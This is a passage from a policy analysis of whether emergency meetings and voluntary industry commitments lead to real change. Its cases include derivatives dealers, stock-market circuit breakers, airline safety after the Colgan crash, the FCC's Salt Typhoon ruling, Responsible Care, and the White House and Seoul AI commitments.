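All 14 dealers individually met the January target, according to the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Progress in Credit Derivatives Markets* (2006), so at least at first the group's total did not mask any that fell short. The backlog shrank even though monthly trading grew by almost half between September 2005 and October 2006.

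Some of the work was simple, such as having staff from two dealers sit in a room and compare their records until they had settled nearly every trade between them. Dealers also used a service to find trades that cancelled each other out and end them early. To keep the backlog from growing again, they moved to electronic confirmation, which rose from 46 to 85 percent of trades. They also promised to answer hedge funds' transfer requests within two hours.

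Most of these solutions existed before the meeting. The electronic system had opened in 2003 and was spreading quickly by 2005. The dealers' trade association, ISDA, had been trying to bring order to transfers since 2002 without much success, and had published its consent procedure shortly before Geithner's meeting. By the end of November 2005, 2,000 firms had signed the procedure. Over the following year, late confirmations of transferred trades fell from about 39,500 to about 940.

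The meeting probably helped most with transfers, where dealers had made little progress for years. The dealers and other firms that GAO interviewed all called the regulators' initiative instrumental and said it had persuaded reluctant customers to sign. They had some reason to speak well of their regulators, but the timing supports their account.

### Still unfixed in 2008

The backlog grew again in 2007. By March, 11,940 trades had been unconfirmed for more than 30 days, partly because four more dealers had started to report and partly because trading had jumped. A bigger surge came that summer, when credit markets became turbulent. Finextra reported that the average dealer's unconfirmed trades rose from about 6,000 in June to about 13,000 in August. Euromoney's *Credit derivatives* judged the original success "far from a mission accomplished".

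That verdict was a little harsh, because the dealers had kept most of their gains. When trading returned to almost the same level in early 2008, the average dealer had only about 7,000 trades outstanding. In June the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding June 9 Meeting on Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (2008) reported electronic confirmation at 91 percent and an 86 percent fall in late confirmations. But the dealers' systems still could not absorb a sudden rush of trading without delays.

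The same meeting's agenda shows that much work remained. These swaps had no central counterparty, a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either fails. Standard contracts did not yet include an auction for settling claims after a default. Regulators also wanted similar improvements for derivatives based on shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities. Lehman Brothers, one of the 14 dealers, went bankrupt in September 2008. About seven months later, in April 2009, the New York Fed reported that clearing houses for credit default swaps had started or were close to starting.

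The dealers had met an ambitious target for their paperwork, but a signed confirmation records what two firms owe each other and doesn't ensure that either can pay. Meanwhile, a larger danger grew elsewhere in the same business. AIG, which was not among the 14 dealers, had sold a great deal of protection through credit default swaps, and the government rescued it in September 2008. GAO pointed out in 2009 that no single regulator had authority over everyone in that market.

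### What the airlines and the dealers had in common

The 14 dealers and the members of CAST were few enough to notice who was not contributing. CAST had fewer than 20 member organisations, several of which represented a whole profession or industry. About 1,000 people attended the January 1995 summit, too many for anyone to bargain with.

Both groups also shared figures without giving secrets to competitors. The dealers sent theirs to a data company, Markit, which combined them and returned the totals and averages. Each dealer could see whether it was doing worse than the rest, and its regulator received its individual figures. CAST protected its members' data with confidentiality rules. The companies that made the White House cyber pledges of 2021 had no such arrangement.

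The groups also kept meeting. The New York Fed had held four meetings with the dealers by June 2008, and they had results to discuss at the second. The dealers then set harder targets. A company that has to report a number in five months has to do more than make an announcement.

Regulators in both cases could put pressure on companies, but in different ways. The FAA could write rules for airlines and inspect them, and an inspector can increase surveillance of an airline that has not considered a risk CAST identified. Nobody regulated credit default swaps as a product in 2005, but each of the 14 dealers had a regulator that could make it harder for the dealer to do business. There is no record in either case of officials threatening a company that refused to take part, so it is hard to know how much this power mattered.

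Finally, the problem could hurt every company. A crash makes people nervous about flying on any airline, and a large default in 2005 could have left all the dealers arguing over who owed what. A shared danger is not enough by itself, since the dealers had faced one for at least two years before Geithner wrote to them. Two cases also cannot show which of their common features led to the improvement. Both are easy to find because somebody kept a count, and equal progress after a meeting would be much harder to notice without one.

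### Were these easy problems?

A sceptic could object that plane crashes and unsigned trades are unusually easy to count, and that no company gains an advantage over its rivals from crashes or lost paperwork.

The first half of the objection is right about the dealers. They set a target for confirming trades, which is easy to count, but no similar target for the harder problem of what would happen if one of them failed. Attention may therefore have gone to the smaller risk because it was easier to count.

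Improvements in aviation safety were hard to measure because fatal accidents, though easy to count, are too rare to show whether any particular fix works, as GAO warned in 2000. Only one of the five teams that had started on fixes had its own way to measure their effect. Three years after the commission set its goal, the FAA, the Transportation Department and the people running the program had not agreed on how to measure progress towards it. The industry spent years developing other measures, such as severity scores and the analysis of ordinary flights. A problem that seems impossible to measure just after an incident may become measurable with continued work.

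The claim about cheating is mostly wrong, because both dealers and airlines could gain from it. A dealer that accepted transfers without consent could win customers from one that didn't, which is why the practice had lasted so long. An airline could save money by skipping a safety project, perhaps for years, before anything went wrong. At the 1995 summit, Randolph Babbitt, the president of the pilots' union, accused airlines of a "myopic focus on cost" that was reducing their margins of safety.

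Dealers became more likely to be caught if they accepted a transferred trade without asking the original dealer. Hedge funds passed nearly all their trades to other dealers, so after an unapproved transfer the original dealer would eventually find an unfamiliar name on its own trade and know which competitor was responsible. Airlines could not check one another's cockpits and maintenance records in this way, so they depended more on CAST's tracking and the FAA's inspectors.

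## When does a meeting lead to binding rules, and when does it replace them?

The FAA's inspectors had some power over the airlines because the agency already had rules to enforce. An emergency meeting cannot create binding rules, but it can make them more or less likely.

A meeting may help officials write a binding rule. Companies know which requirements would work in practice, so officials who settle the details with them early can write a better rule and face less opposition. If this happens, we would expect the final rule to resemble what people agreed at the meeting. A meeting may instead remove the pressure for a rule, because the companies promise to act, the problem looks under control, and opponents of regulation can point to the promise. In that case, we would expect officials to cite the companies' voluntary steps when they explain why no rule is necessary. A rule may also have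 been on its way before the meeting, in which case the meeting had little to do with it.

### Trading pauses within weeks

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market dropped so fast that about 30 of the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index lost at least 10 percent of their value in five minutes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | The market crashes |
| 10 May | Mary Schapiro, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), meets the heads of six exchanges |
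| 18 May | The exchanges propose rules for pausing trading |
| June | The SEC approves the pauses as a pilot |
| 10 December | The pilot's planned end date |

The SEC (2010) announced on the day of the meeting that the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, had agreed on a "structural framework" and would refine it over the next day. Cahill's *SEC Announces Proposed Circuit Breaker Rules for Individual Stocks* (2010) gives the terms they filed a week later. Trading in an S&P 500 stock would pause if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes.

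The exchanges could move this fast because they write their own rules, and the SEC, which hosted the meeting, could make those rules binding by approving them. The exchanges also had a reason to want a shared rule, since an exchange that halts trading in a falling share alone may send the sellers to its rivals. Schapiro thought "disparate trading rules and conventions" had made the crash worse. The SEC described the filings as a consensus the exchanges had reached after she convened them. The dealers of 2005 had a similar problem, because none of them could refuse transferred trades alone.

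This is the clearest example of a meeting that prepared a rule, but the rule was narrow and left harder questions open. Investment Executive's *SEC approves stock by stock circuit breaker rules* (2010) reports that Schapiro was still studying whether to place obligations on market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares. The exchanges could not decide that for the market makers. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the pauses with price bands that limit how far a share can move, which continued the pilot's basic idea.

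### A rule already in draft

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2013 | The SEC proposes a rule on the reliability of trading systems |
| 22 August | A technical failure halts trading in Nasdaq-listed shares |
| 12 September | The SEC's new chair, Mary Jo White, meets the heads of the exchanges and clearing houses |
| 12 November | The exchanges report general agreement on improvements |
| November 2014 | The SEC adopts the systems rule |

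The September meeting deserves little credit for the systems rule. On the day of the halt, three weeks before she met the exchanges, White (2013) promised in *Statement on Nasdaq Trading Interruption* to advance rules that the SEC had "proposed earlier this year". The halt may have made the proposal harder to oppose, but it would have done that without a meeting.

The meeting dealt with narrower matters. According to MIAX (2013), an options exchange that took part, the exchanges had 60 days to complete tasks that included improving how they tell one another about a halt, reviewing their rules for cancelling trades and reopening, and proposing "kill switches" that stop trading in an emergency. By the deadline, according to ICE (2013), they had reached general agreement on some recommendations and a preliminary timetable, and left the details to later rule filings.

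The exchanges may have argued that this work made the systems rule unnecessary, but the SEC adopted it the following year. The rule requires exchanges and other central firms to keep their systems robust, test their backups and report serious failures to the SEC. Even though it already had a draft, the SEC took about 15 months after the halt to finish the rule, compared with about a month for the trading pauses.

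### Pledges after the Colgan Air crash

The FAA's "Call to Action" of 2009 followed the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York. Colgan was a regional carrier flying for Continental Airlines, and investigators soon looked into its pilots' training and fatigue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2009 | The crash kills 50 people |
| 10–11 June | Congress holds hearings |
| 15 June | Airlines, pilots' unions and the FAA meet in Washington |
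| 24 June | The FAA publishes a plan with ten initiatives |
| 4 February 2010 | The Transportation Department's inspector general criticises progress |
| 1 August 2010 | The Airline Safety Act becomes law |
| February 2020 | The FAA publishes the mentoring rule that the Act required |
| May 2021 | The FAA completes the rule on pilot records that the Act required |
| Late 2024 | Airlines must comply fully with the records rule |

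Randolph Babbitt, the former pilots' union president who had criticised airlines' cost-cutting at the 1995 summit, now headed the FAA. State Aviation Journal's *Call to Action Leads to Improvements in Pilot Training* reports that the airlines agreed to check more of a pilot's records before hiring. People at the meeting also recommended that experienced pilots mentor junior ones. Babbitt said he would ask every airline to run a safety programme for staff to report their own mistakes and another to analyse flight recordings, as US Airways had done at Charlotte.

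Babbitt then asked for the promises in writing, which hosts of emergency meetings rarely do. The inspector general, Scovel, reviewed the replies and told Congress in *Progress and Challenges With FAA's Call to Action for Airline Safety* (2010) that 80 of 98 airlines had answered, and that many had made only a partial commitment or none.

| Request | Already doing it | New promise | No promise, or unclear | Not applicable |
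|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants for all their FAA records | 46 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Make smaller partner airlines adopt the best safety practices | 35 | 1 | 15 | 29 |
| Analyse flight recordings | 14 | 41 | 25 | 0 |
| Let staff report mistakes | 50 | 19 | 11 | 0 |

The FAA was much more positive about the same replies, calculating in *Answering the Call to Action on Airline Safety and Pilot Training* (2010) that airlines with 94 percent of the aircraft had both safety programmes or intended to have them. Both counts can be right because small airlines have few planes. But regional carriers had been involved in the last six fatal accidents, and the FAA had particularly wanted smaller and regional airlines to join. Twelve airlines said they were too small to analyse flight recordings or could not afford to.

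Scovel mainly criticised the FAA for not following up. It did not set dates, ask whether the airlines' plans would work or chase the 18 that had not replied. Some of its checks were also weak. At one airline, an inspector confirmed that the training programme met the regulations but also noted that a captain had crashed the simulator during a standard departure. The FAA's form had no question about whether the pilot passed. Scovel found that eight of the ten initiatives were behind schedule or missing their goals.

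Six months later Congress made several of the unfinished items law. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act, but Challenges Remain* (2013) reports that the Act required rules on mentoring and a central database of pilot records that airlines would have to check before hiring. The two safety programmes stayed voluntary, and Congress asked the FAA only to report on them and help small airlines set them up. In 2009, 55 airlines had said they were analysing flight recordings or planned to. By January 2012, 38 of the 88 airlines then operating were doing so, including 22 of the 24 largest but only five of the 41 smallest. The promises had no common deadline, so some of the other airlines may still have meant to keep them.

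The Act also went well beyond what the airlines had offered. It required co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, six times the old minimum. Airlines objected that the quality of a pilot's experience mattered more than the hours. Scovel had named pilot experience among the issues the Call to Action left out, so this part of the law can't have come from the meeting.

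The meeting more plausibly led to the new rules on rest for pilots. The FAA had last changed the old rules in 1985, and it proposed a replacement in 1995 but later had to withdraw it because of "overwhelming industry opposition". After the 2009 meeting, a committee of airlines and unions agreed on recommendations within a few months. The FAA still missed its own deadline for a draft and issued new rules for passenger airlines only after the Act had ordered it to, so the committee and Congress probably both deserve some credit.

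The law did not guarantee speed either. For the co-pilots' certificate, Congress made the full requirement apply automatically in August 2013 if the FAA had not finished its rule. The FAA's draft let pilots with military experience or an aviation degree qualify with fewer hours, so airlines that wanted this option had a reason not to delay the rule. The FAA finished it in July 2013. The mentoring rule had a deadline of August 2011 for a first draft but no such fallback, and the FAA published the final version in February 2020, according to *Flight Crewmember Mentoring, Leadership, and Professional Development* by the Families of Continental Flight 3407.

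The pilot records database took even longer. Claims Journal (2021) reports that federal accident investigators named the FAA's failure to finish it as a contributing factor in the fatal 2019 crash of an Atlas Air cargo plane. In the meantime, an airline's voluntary promise to ask for more records was useful.

The victims' families kept lobbying throughout. *Commend FAA, DOT, Biden Administration for Pushing Project Over the Finish Line* (Families of Continental Flight 3407, 2021) reports more than 75 trips to Washington over 12 years. ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair companies, complained about the Act's burdens and attributed the Act's safety provisions to the families' "highly effective public lobbying campaign". ARSA had little reason to flatter the families, so this is fairly good evidence that their lobbying influenced the Act.

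### Salt Typhoon and the ruling that lasted ten months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2024 | White House officials meet telephone executives |
| 5 December | The chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Jessica Rosenworcel, proposes a security ruling |
| 15 January 2025 | The FCC adopts it |
| 20 January | President Trump takes office, and Brendan Carr becomes the FCC's chairman |
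| 18 February | Three trade associations ask the FCC to withdraw the ruling |
| 16 October | The associations describe the carriers' voluntary steps |
| 20 November | The FCC withdraws the ruling by two votes to one |
| 24 September 2026 | Two senators introduce a bill for voluntary standards |

The White House meeting produced no public promises, but participants discussed the problem frankly. West Hawaii Today quotes one who thought the only solution was "ripping out and replacing whole sections of the networks", which the companies had been slow to pay for. Thirteen days after the meeting, Rosenworcel made her proposal. The FCC fact sheet on it cites the hack as the reason, not the meeting, and the carriers had not agreed to its terms, so there is little sign that the meeting led to the ruling.

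Rosenworcel relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires phone companies to build networks that allow lawful police wiretaps. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" happens only with legal authority. The FCC read this as a duty to keep hackers out of the whole network. It said carriers were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and asking for a second proof of identity at login. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed requiring companies to certify their security plans every year, but it never opened the proposal for public comment, so the requirement never became binding.

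The new majority gave its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). It argued that the agency could enforce CALEA only after making rules through notice and public comment, which its predecessors had skipped. It said that "switching premises" covered only part of a network, and that "interception" meant capturing messages in transit, whereas passwords and logins also protect stored data. It also thought the ruling was bad policy because it imposed the same vague requirements on every carrier, regardless of size or risk, and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first.

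The majority then noted that carriers had voluntarily agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster, review who had access to their systems, shut off unnecessary outbound connections, hunt for intruders and share more information. Leading carriers were also setting up a new ISAC. The majority thought these steps showed that collaboration worked and made the ruling unnecessary.

This fits the replacement reading almost exactly, except that the FCC credited its own talks with carriers during 2025, not the White House meeting. The steps also do poorly on the five questions for a lasting outcome. The trade associations said that carriers had taken some of them "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The FCC's order doesn't name the carriers that took each step, set completion dates or appoint anyone to check. None of the listed steps is as drastic as replacing sections of the network. The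 FCC also conceded in the order that hackers were still exploiting some of the weaknesses.

In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) dissented. She supported collaboration but not as a substitute for obligations, and warned that after the next breach there would be "no standards to measure compliance". The majority had listed other security requirements that carriers already faced, such as those under securities law. She replied that the FCC therefore accepted that requirements were sometimes necessary, and that the ones it listed had not stopped Salt Typhoon. She also read CALEA as requiring carriers to secure their networks. She argued that if the problem was vagueness and a lack of public comment, the FCC should fix the ruling. She had proposed a bipartisan process to do that, but the majority declined.

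The majority had the stronger argument about procedure. The phrase "switching premises" also weakens Gomez's argument, since it appears in the passage she quoted. But these are reasons to write a narrower rule with public comment, and the only reason the majority gave for not trying was its faith in collaboration. It was hard to check whether collaboration was working. The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had asked AT&T and Verizon in June for proof that they had fixed their networks, and that neither provided any.

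The voluntary steps probably didn't change Carr's mind about the ruling. He had already made the "switching premises" objection when he voted against the ruling in January 2025, nine months before the associations' letter (TV Technology, *Incoming FCC Chair Carr Blasts Agency's Response to Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*). The carriers' promises mattered more to what happened next, because they let the FCC withdraw the ruling without having to write a new policy. The associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying it preserved the "agility" they needed against fast-changing threats.

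The FCC still imposes some security rules. In June 2026 it approved requirements for the systems that send emergency alerts, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). Participants must use strong passwords, install security fixes promptly and run firewalls. The FCC had expected much the same precautions of phone companies in January 2025, but the new requirements apply far more narrowly.

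Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have a working group write voluntary practices for phone companies and review them every two years. A company could choose to have an independent assessor certify it, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Warner had criticised the FCC for abandoning "an enforceable, standards-based approach", so his support for a voluntary one suggests that he saw little chance of passing anything stronger. The bill would at least provide a written standard and an optional outside assessment, both of which the carriers' promises lack.

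Senator Ron Wyden thinks the best chance for binding rules came much earlier, in 2022. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Wyden says that if it had come out in 2022, Congress could have required security standards in time to prevent the hack. That may be too hopeful, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report for early reconnaissance but did not get in through it, and Congress has not passed such standards since the hack.

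### Powers, drafts, victims and elections

Clear legal powers helped the SEC most. Nobody doubted that it could approve an exchange's rule, so an agreement reached in its meetings could become binding within weeks. The FCC had to find its authority in a wiretapping law, which gave opponents an argument unrelated to the safety of phone networks. But legal powers are not enough, since the FAA could always have rewritten its rules on pilots' rest and didn't do so for more than two decades.

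A draft rule written before the incident also helps less than the Nasdaq case suggests. The FAA proposed new rules on crew training in January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash. It received over 3,000 pages of comments, decided to revise the proposal, and still had no final rule four years later. The strength of the industry's opposition, which the Call to Action did not remove, may explain the difference.

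The families of the Colgan victims knew what they had lost and which agency to blame, and they kept lobbying after the news coverage ended. Most people whose phone records Salt Typhoon took could not do the same, because official statements gave too little detail for them to tell whether they had been affected. The best-known targets, Trump and Vice President JD Vance, had little need to lobby, but the FCC withdrew the ruling during their administration.

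The change of government best explains why the ruling was reversed when it was. The FCC had adopted it without public comment five days before the handover, and a new majority could undo it with a single vote. A slower process would have produced a rule that was harder to reverse, but it could not have finished before 20 January. The Airline Safety Act was more durable because only Congress could repeal it. The FAA took almost 11 years to write the pilot records rule, but it remained legally required to do so through two changes of president.

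## Do companies that sign voluntary commitments behave differently from those that do not?

Unlike the Airline Safety Act, which applied to every airline, a voluntary commitment covers only the companies that choose to sign it. Researchers can use the companies that don't sign to get some idea of what would have happened without the commitment.

Case histories rarely allow a comparison between companies that sign commitments and similar companies that do not. Derivatives dealers cut their backlog of unsigned trades after meeting the New York Fed, but all 14 of the largest dealers took part, so there was no similar group to compare them with. A comparison would need a case in which, for example, some software companies promised ministers that they would fix serious flaws in their products and others refused.

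| | Flaws per company before the pledge | Flaws per company after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 40 | 30 | –10 |
| Non-signers | 60 | 50 | –10 |

Companies that signed the pledge improved by 25 percent, but those that refused improved by just as much, so the signers' improvement is not evidence that the pledge had an effect. Signers had far fewer flaws than refusers afterwards, but they already had fewer before the pledge.

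Comparing how signers and non-signers change over time is better but still not enough, because companies decide for themselves whether to sign. Those that already plan to improve may be the most willing to promise it. Companies in trouble may also sign to deflect criticism, which can make a useful pledge look worthless. A good study therefore needs data on both groups from before and after the pledge, and some way to account for why companies signed. The studies that come closest are about banks and chemical plants.

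### Banks that promised to keep lending

Western European banks had funded a lending boom in emerging Europe with money they borrowed cheaply at home. After Lehman failed in 2008, each had a reason to pull its money out before the others did. On 27 November six of them wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 to ask for coordinated action. The Vienna Initiative began in February 2009. Seventeen banks joined and signed country-specific letters pledging to maintain their exposure and support their local subsidiaries.

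*Taming the herd?* (De Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues, 2015) compared lending by more than 350 banks in the region. Domestic and foreign banks both cut credit sharply, but the foreign banks that had signed were relatively stable lenders. The paper found no evidence that these banks kept their promises to some countries by taking money out of others where they had promised nothing.

Earlier findings on the initiative are more mixed. *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism* (Glocker and Url, 2025) reviews one study that found credit fell less in the countries the initiative targeted, and another that found lending stayed stable mostly at the subsidiaries of participating banks. A third found that lending shrank despite the initiative. These findings can all be true, since a promise may slow a fall in lending without stopping it.

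Glocker and Url compared 15 of the banks that signed with 15 other western banks active in the region and 25 that were not. They found that banks with weaker balance sheets in 2008 were more likely to sign. The signers' share prices became more than three times as volatile during the crisis years as before, while volatility roughly doubled in the other two groups. Four Greek banks account for much of a second surge in volatility among the signers in 2010.

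A weak bank would usually cut its lending more than a strong one, so this kind of self-selection makes the signers' steadiness more impressive. Another kind is still possible, because a bank with a large business in the region had more to lose by leaving and might have stayed without signing anything.

International lenders also committed €24.5 billion in 2009, and a bank could get a share only if it signed a letter, accepted close monitoring and strengthened its capital. De Haas and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of the letters, the funding and its conditions, and the effect of the letters alone is unknown. The letters may have helped by themselves, since media coverage of them reached nervous investors. Glocker and Url used daily share prices and found that the initiative's measures made investors less likely to treat all the signers as one bad risk.

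### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

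Responsible Care is one of the best tests of a voluntary commitment without penalties, because hundreds of chemical companies did not join and the federal Toxic Release Inventory recorded what individual plants released. It did not come out of an emergency meeting, since officials did not convene the companies.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution limits. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but in principle a company could do that by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

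King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They had to make very different plants comparable, and did it in stages:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, making a given type of chemical, would normally release in that year.
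3. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual releases and that estimate, so that a dirty plant was one that released more than its size and products would explain.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and followed the change from year to year.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirty by this measure, large or well known. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the programme had not made its members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

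From 1990, after the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. This difference remained significant when each company served as its own baseline.

However, King and Lenox suggest that the programme may also have affected non-members by drawing the attention of campaigners and customers to them. If so, non-members are not a reliable guide to what would have happened without Responsible Care, and the programme could have helped the whole industry while appearing to have failed its members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, did fall by nearly half over the period.

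### A stronger guard against self-selection

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought the data and methods in King and Lenox's earlier study were too weak to settle the matter. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own work, they pointed out that King and Lenox had relied on plants' own reports of how their output changed. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter that as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also worried that companies struggling to cut pollution had joined the programme to get help, which would make it look worse than it was.

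The researchers looked for an instrumental variable, which here means something that pushed a company to join Responsible Care but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, even though the New Jersey regulators have no power there. If plants like the one in Louisiana then perform differently from similar plants whose owners had no such push, membership is the likely reason.

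The method assumes that nothing Dow learns in New Jersey makes it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't completely rule out that kind of learning.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. A member's plant could still have become cleaner, but by less than if it had not joined.

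The direction of this result is more certain than its exact size, because neither the draft nor the later version found that the programme reduced pollution. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and in a few versions of the analysis it found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee.

King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could tell which ones were serious. Once they have all signed the same code, a careless company looks like a careful one and has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution. This is close to Edelman's argument about symbols and reassurance.

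The codes were also supposed to reduce accidents, which cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied these in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and their published results were more favourable to the programme than those on pollution. That would make sense, because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas people living nearby bear most of the harm from its routine emissions.

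The trade association later changed the programme and required outside certification from 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He thinks effective programmes generally have impartial checks on their members and discipline them through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

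### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to oversee than Responsible Care, and government regulation reduced competition among them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

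This is a single case, but research on a larger group of companies also suggests that inspectors matter. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study when facilities that had committed to regulating themselves went on to comply better with the law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through, which is discouraging for officials who meet with such a company after an accident.

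Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This seems to conflict with King's view that threats help, but they may partly be describing different kinds of threat. A company that signs because officials are about to punish it mainly wants to avoid the punishment, and signing achieves that. Regular inspection of a whole industry gives every company a reason to keep its promise later, and reassures companies that spend money on compliance that their rivals have to do the same. Officials may also mostly threaten companies that were already less willing to comply, which would be another case of selection.

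An official who threatens companies into signing may get more promises, but the companies may keep fewer of them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### The White House and Seoul commitments on AI

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden joined them briefly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about five months earlier, and officials were worried about what more powerful systems might do, though no particular accident had prompted the meeting. The immediate results were modest. The government announced $140 million for research institutes, and several developers agreed to let the public test their models at a hacker conference that August.

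Seven companies accepted the longer list of eight commitments on 21 July. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market, so a company behind its rivals could have released its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. The White House changed the wording for the September signers to cover any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

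Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the 16 companies had done. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the White House's wording.

| Commitment | Tests | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Try to break the model before release | 3 | Do outsiders take part? |
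| Share information about risks | 4 | Does the company share it with government? |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Do its existing rewards cover AI systems? |
| Mark AI-generated content | 4 | Can users check whether its tools made an image? |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | Does it report their limitations? |
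| Research risks to society | 4 | Does it "empower" its trust and safety teams? |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 3 | Does it support AI training for students and workers? |

A company passed a test if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the White House text described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports so that each company controlled the evidence used to judge it.

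The companies' average score on the eight commitments was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On six of the commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most could be kept and documented. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier tended to do better.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must have averaged a little over 50 percent. Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look, because the White House asked the same things of every signer, including companies that mostly don't develop models.

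Secrecy may explain some of the other low scores. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its most valuable property, and only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. A low score therefore shows that outsiders can't verify that a company kept a promise, but it doesn't show that the company broke it.

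High scores don't necessarily show that signing changed a company's behavior. The researchers looked for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before any company signed, so a company could pass a test with a practice it already had. The dates put Apple at a disadvantage because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The study by Wang and colleagues is a good audit of the public record, but it can't show that signing changed anything, because they scored only signers and did not measure them before they signed. Early signers may have scored better because the promises worked, because the White House had first invited the companies that already did the most, or because large AI developers publish more documents.

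The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline for publishing a document. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signers included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and a company was not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

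Not every signer published its document by the agreed date, which anyone can check. It is much harder to tell whether a company would stop work on a model that reached the company's threshold. Companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have reached them. Members of Responsible Care similarly set their own targets and graded their own progress.

### How far do banks and chemical plants resemble AI?

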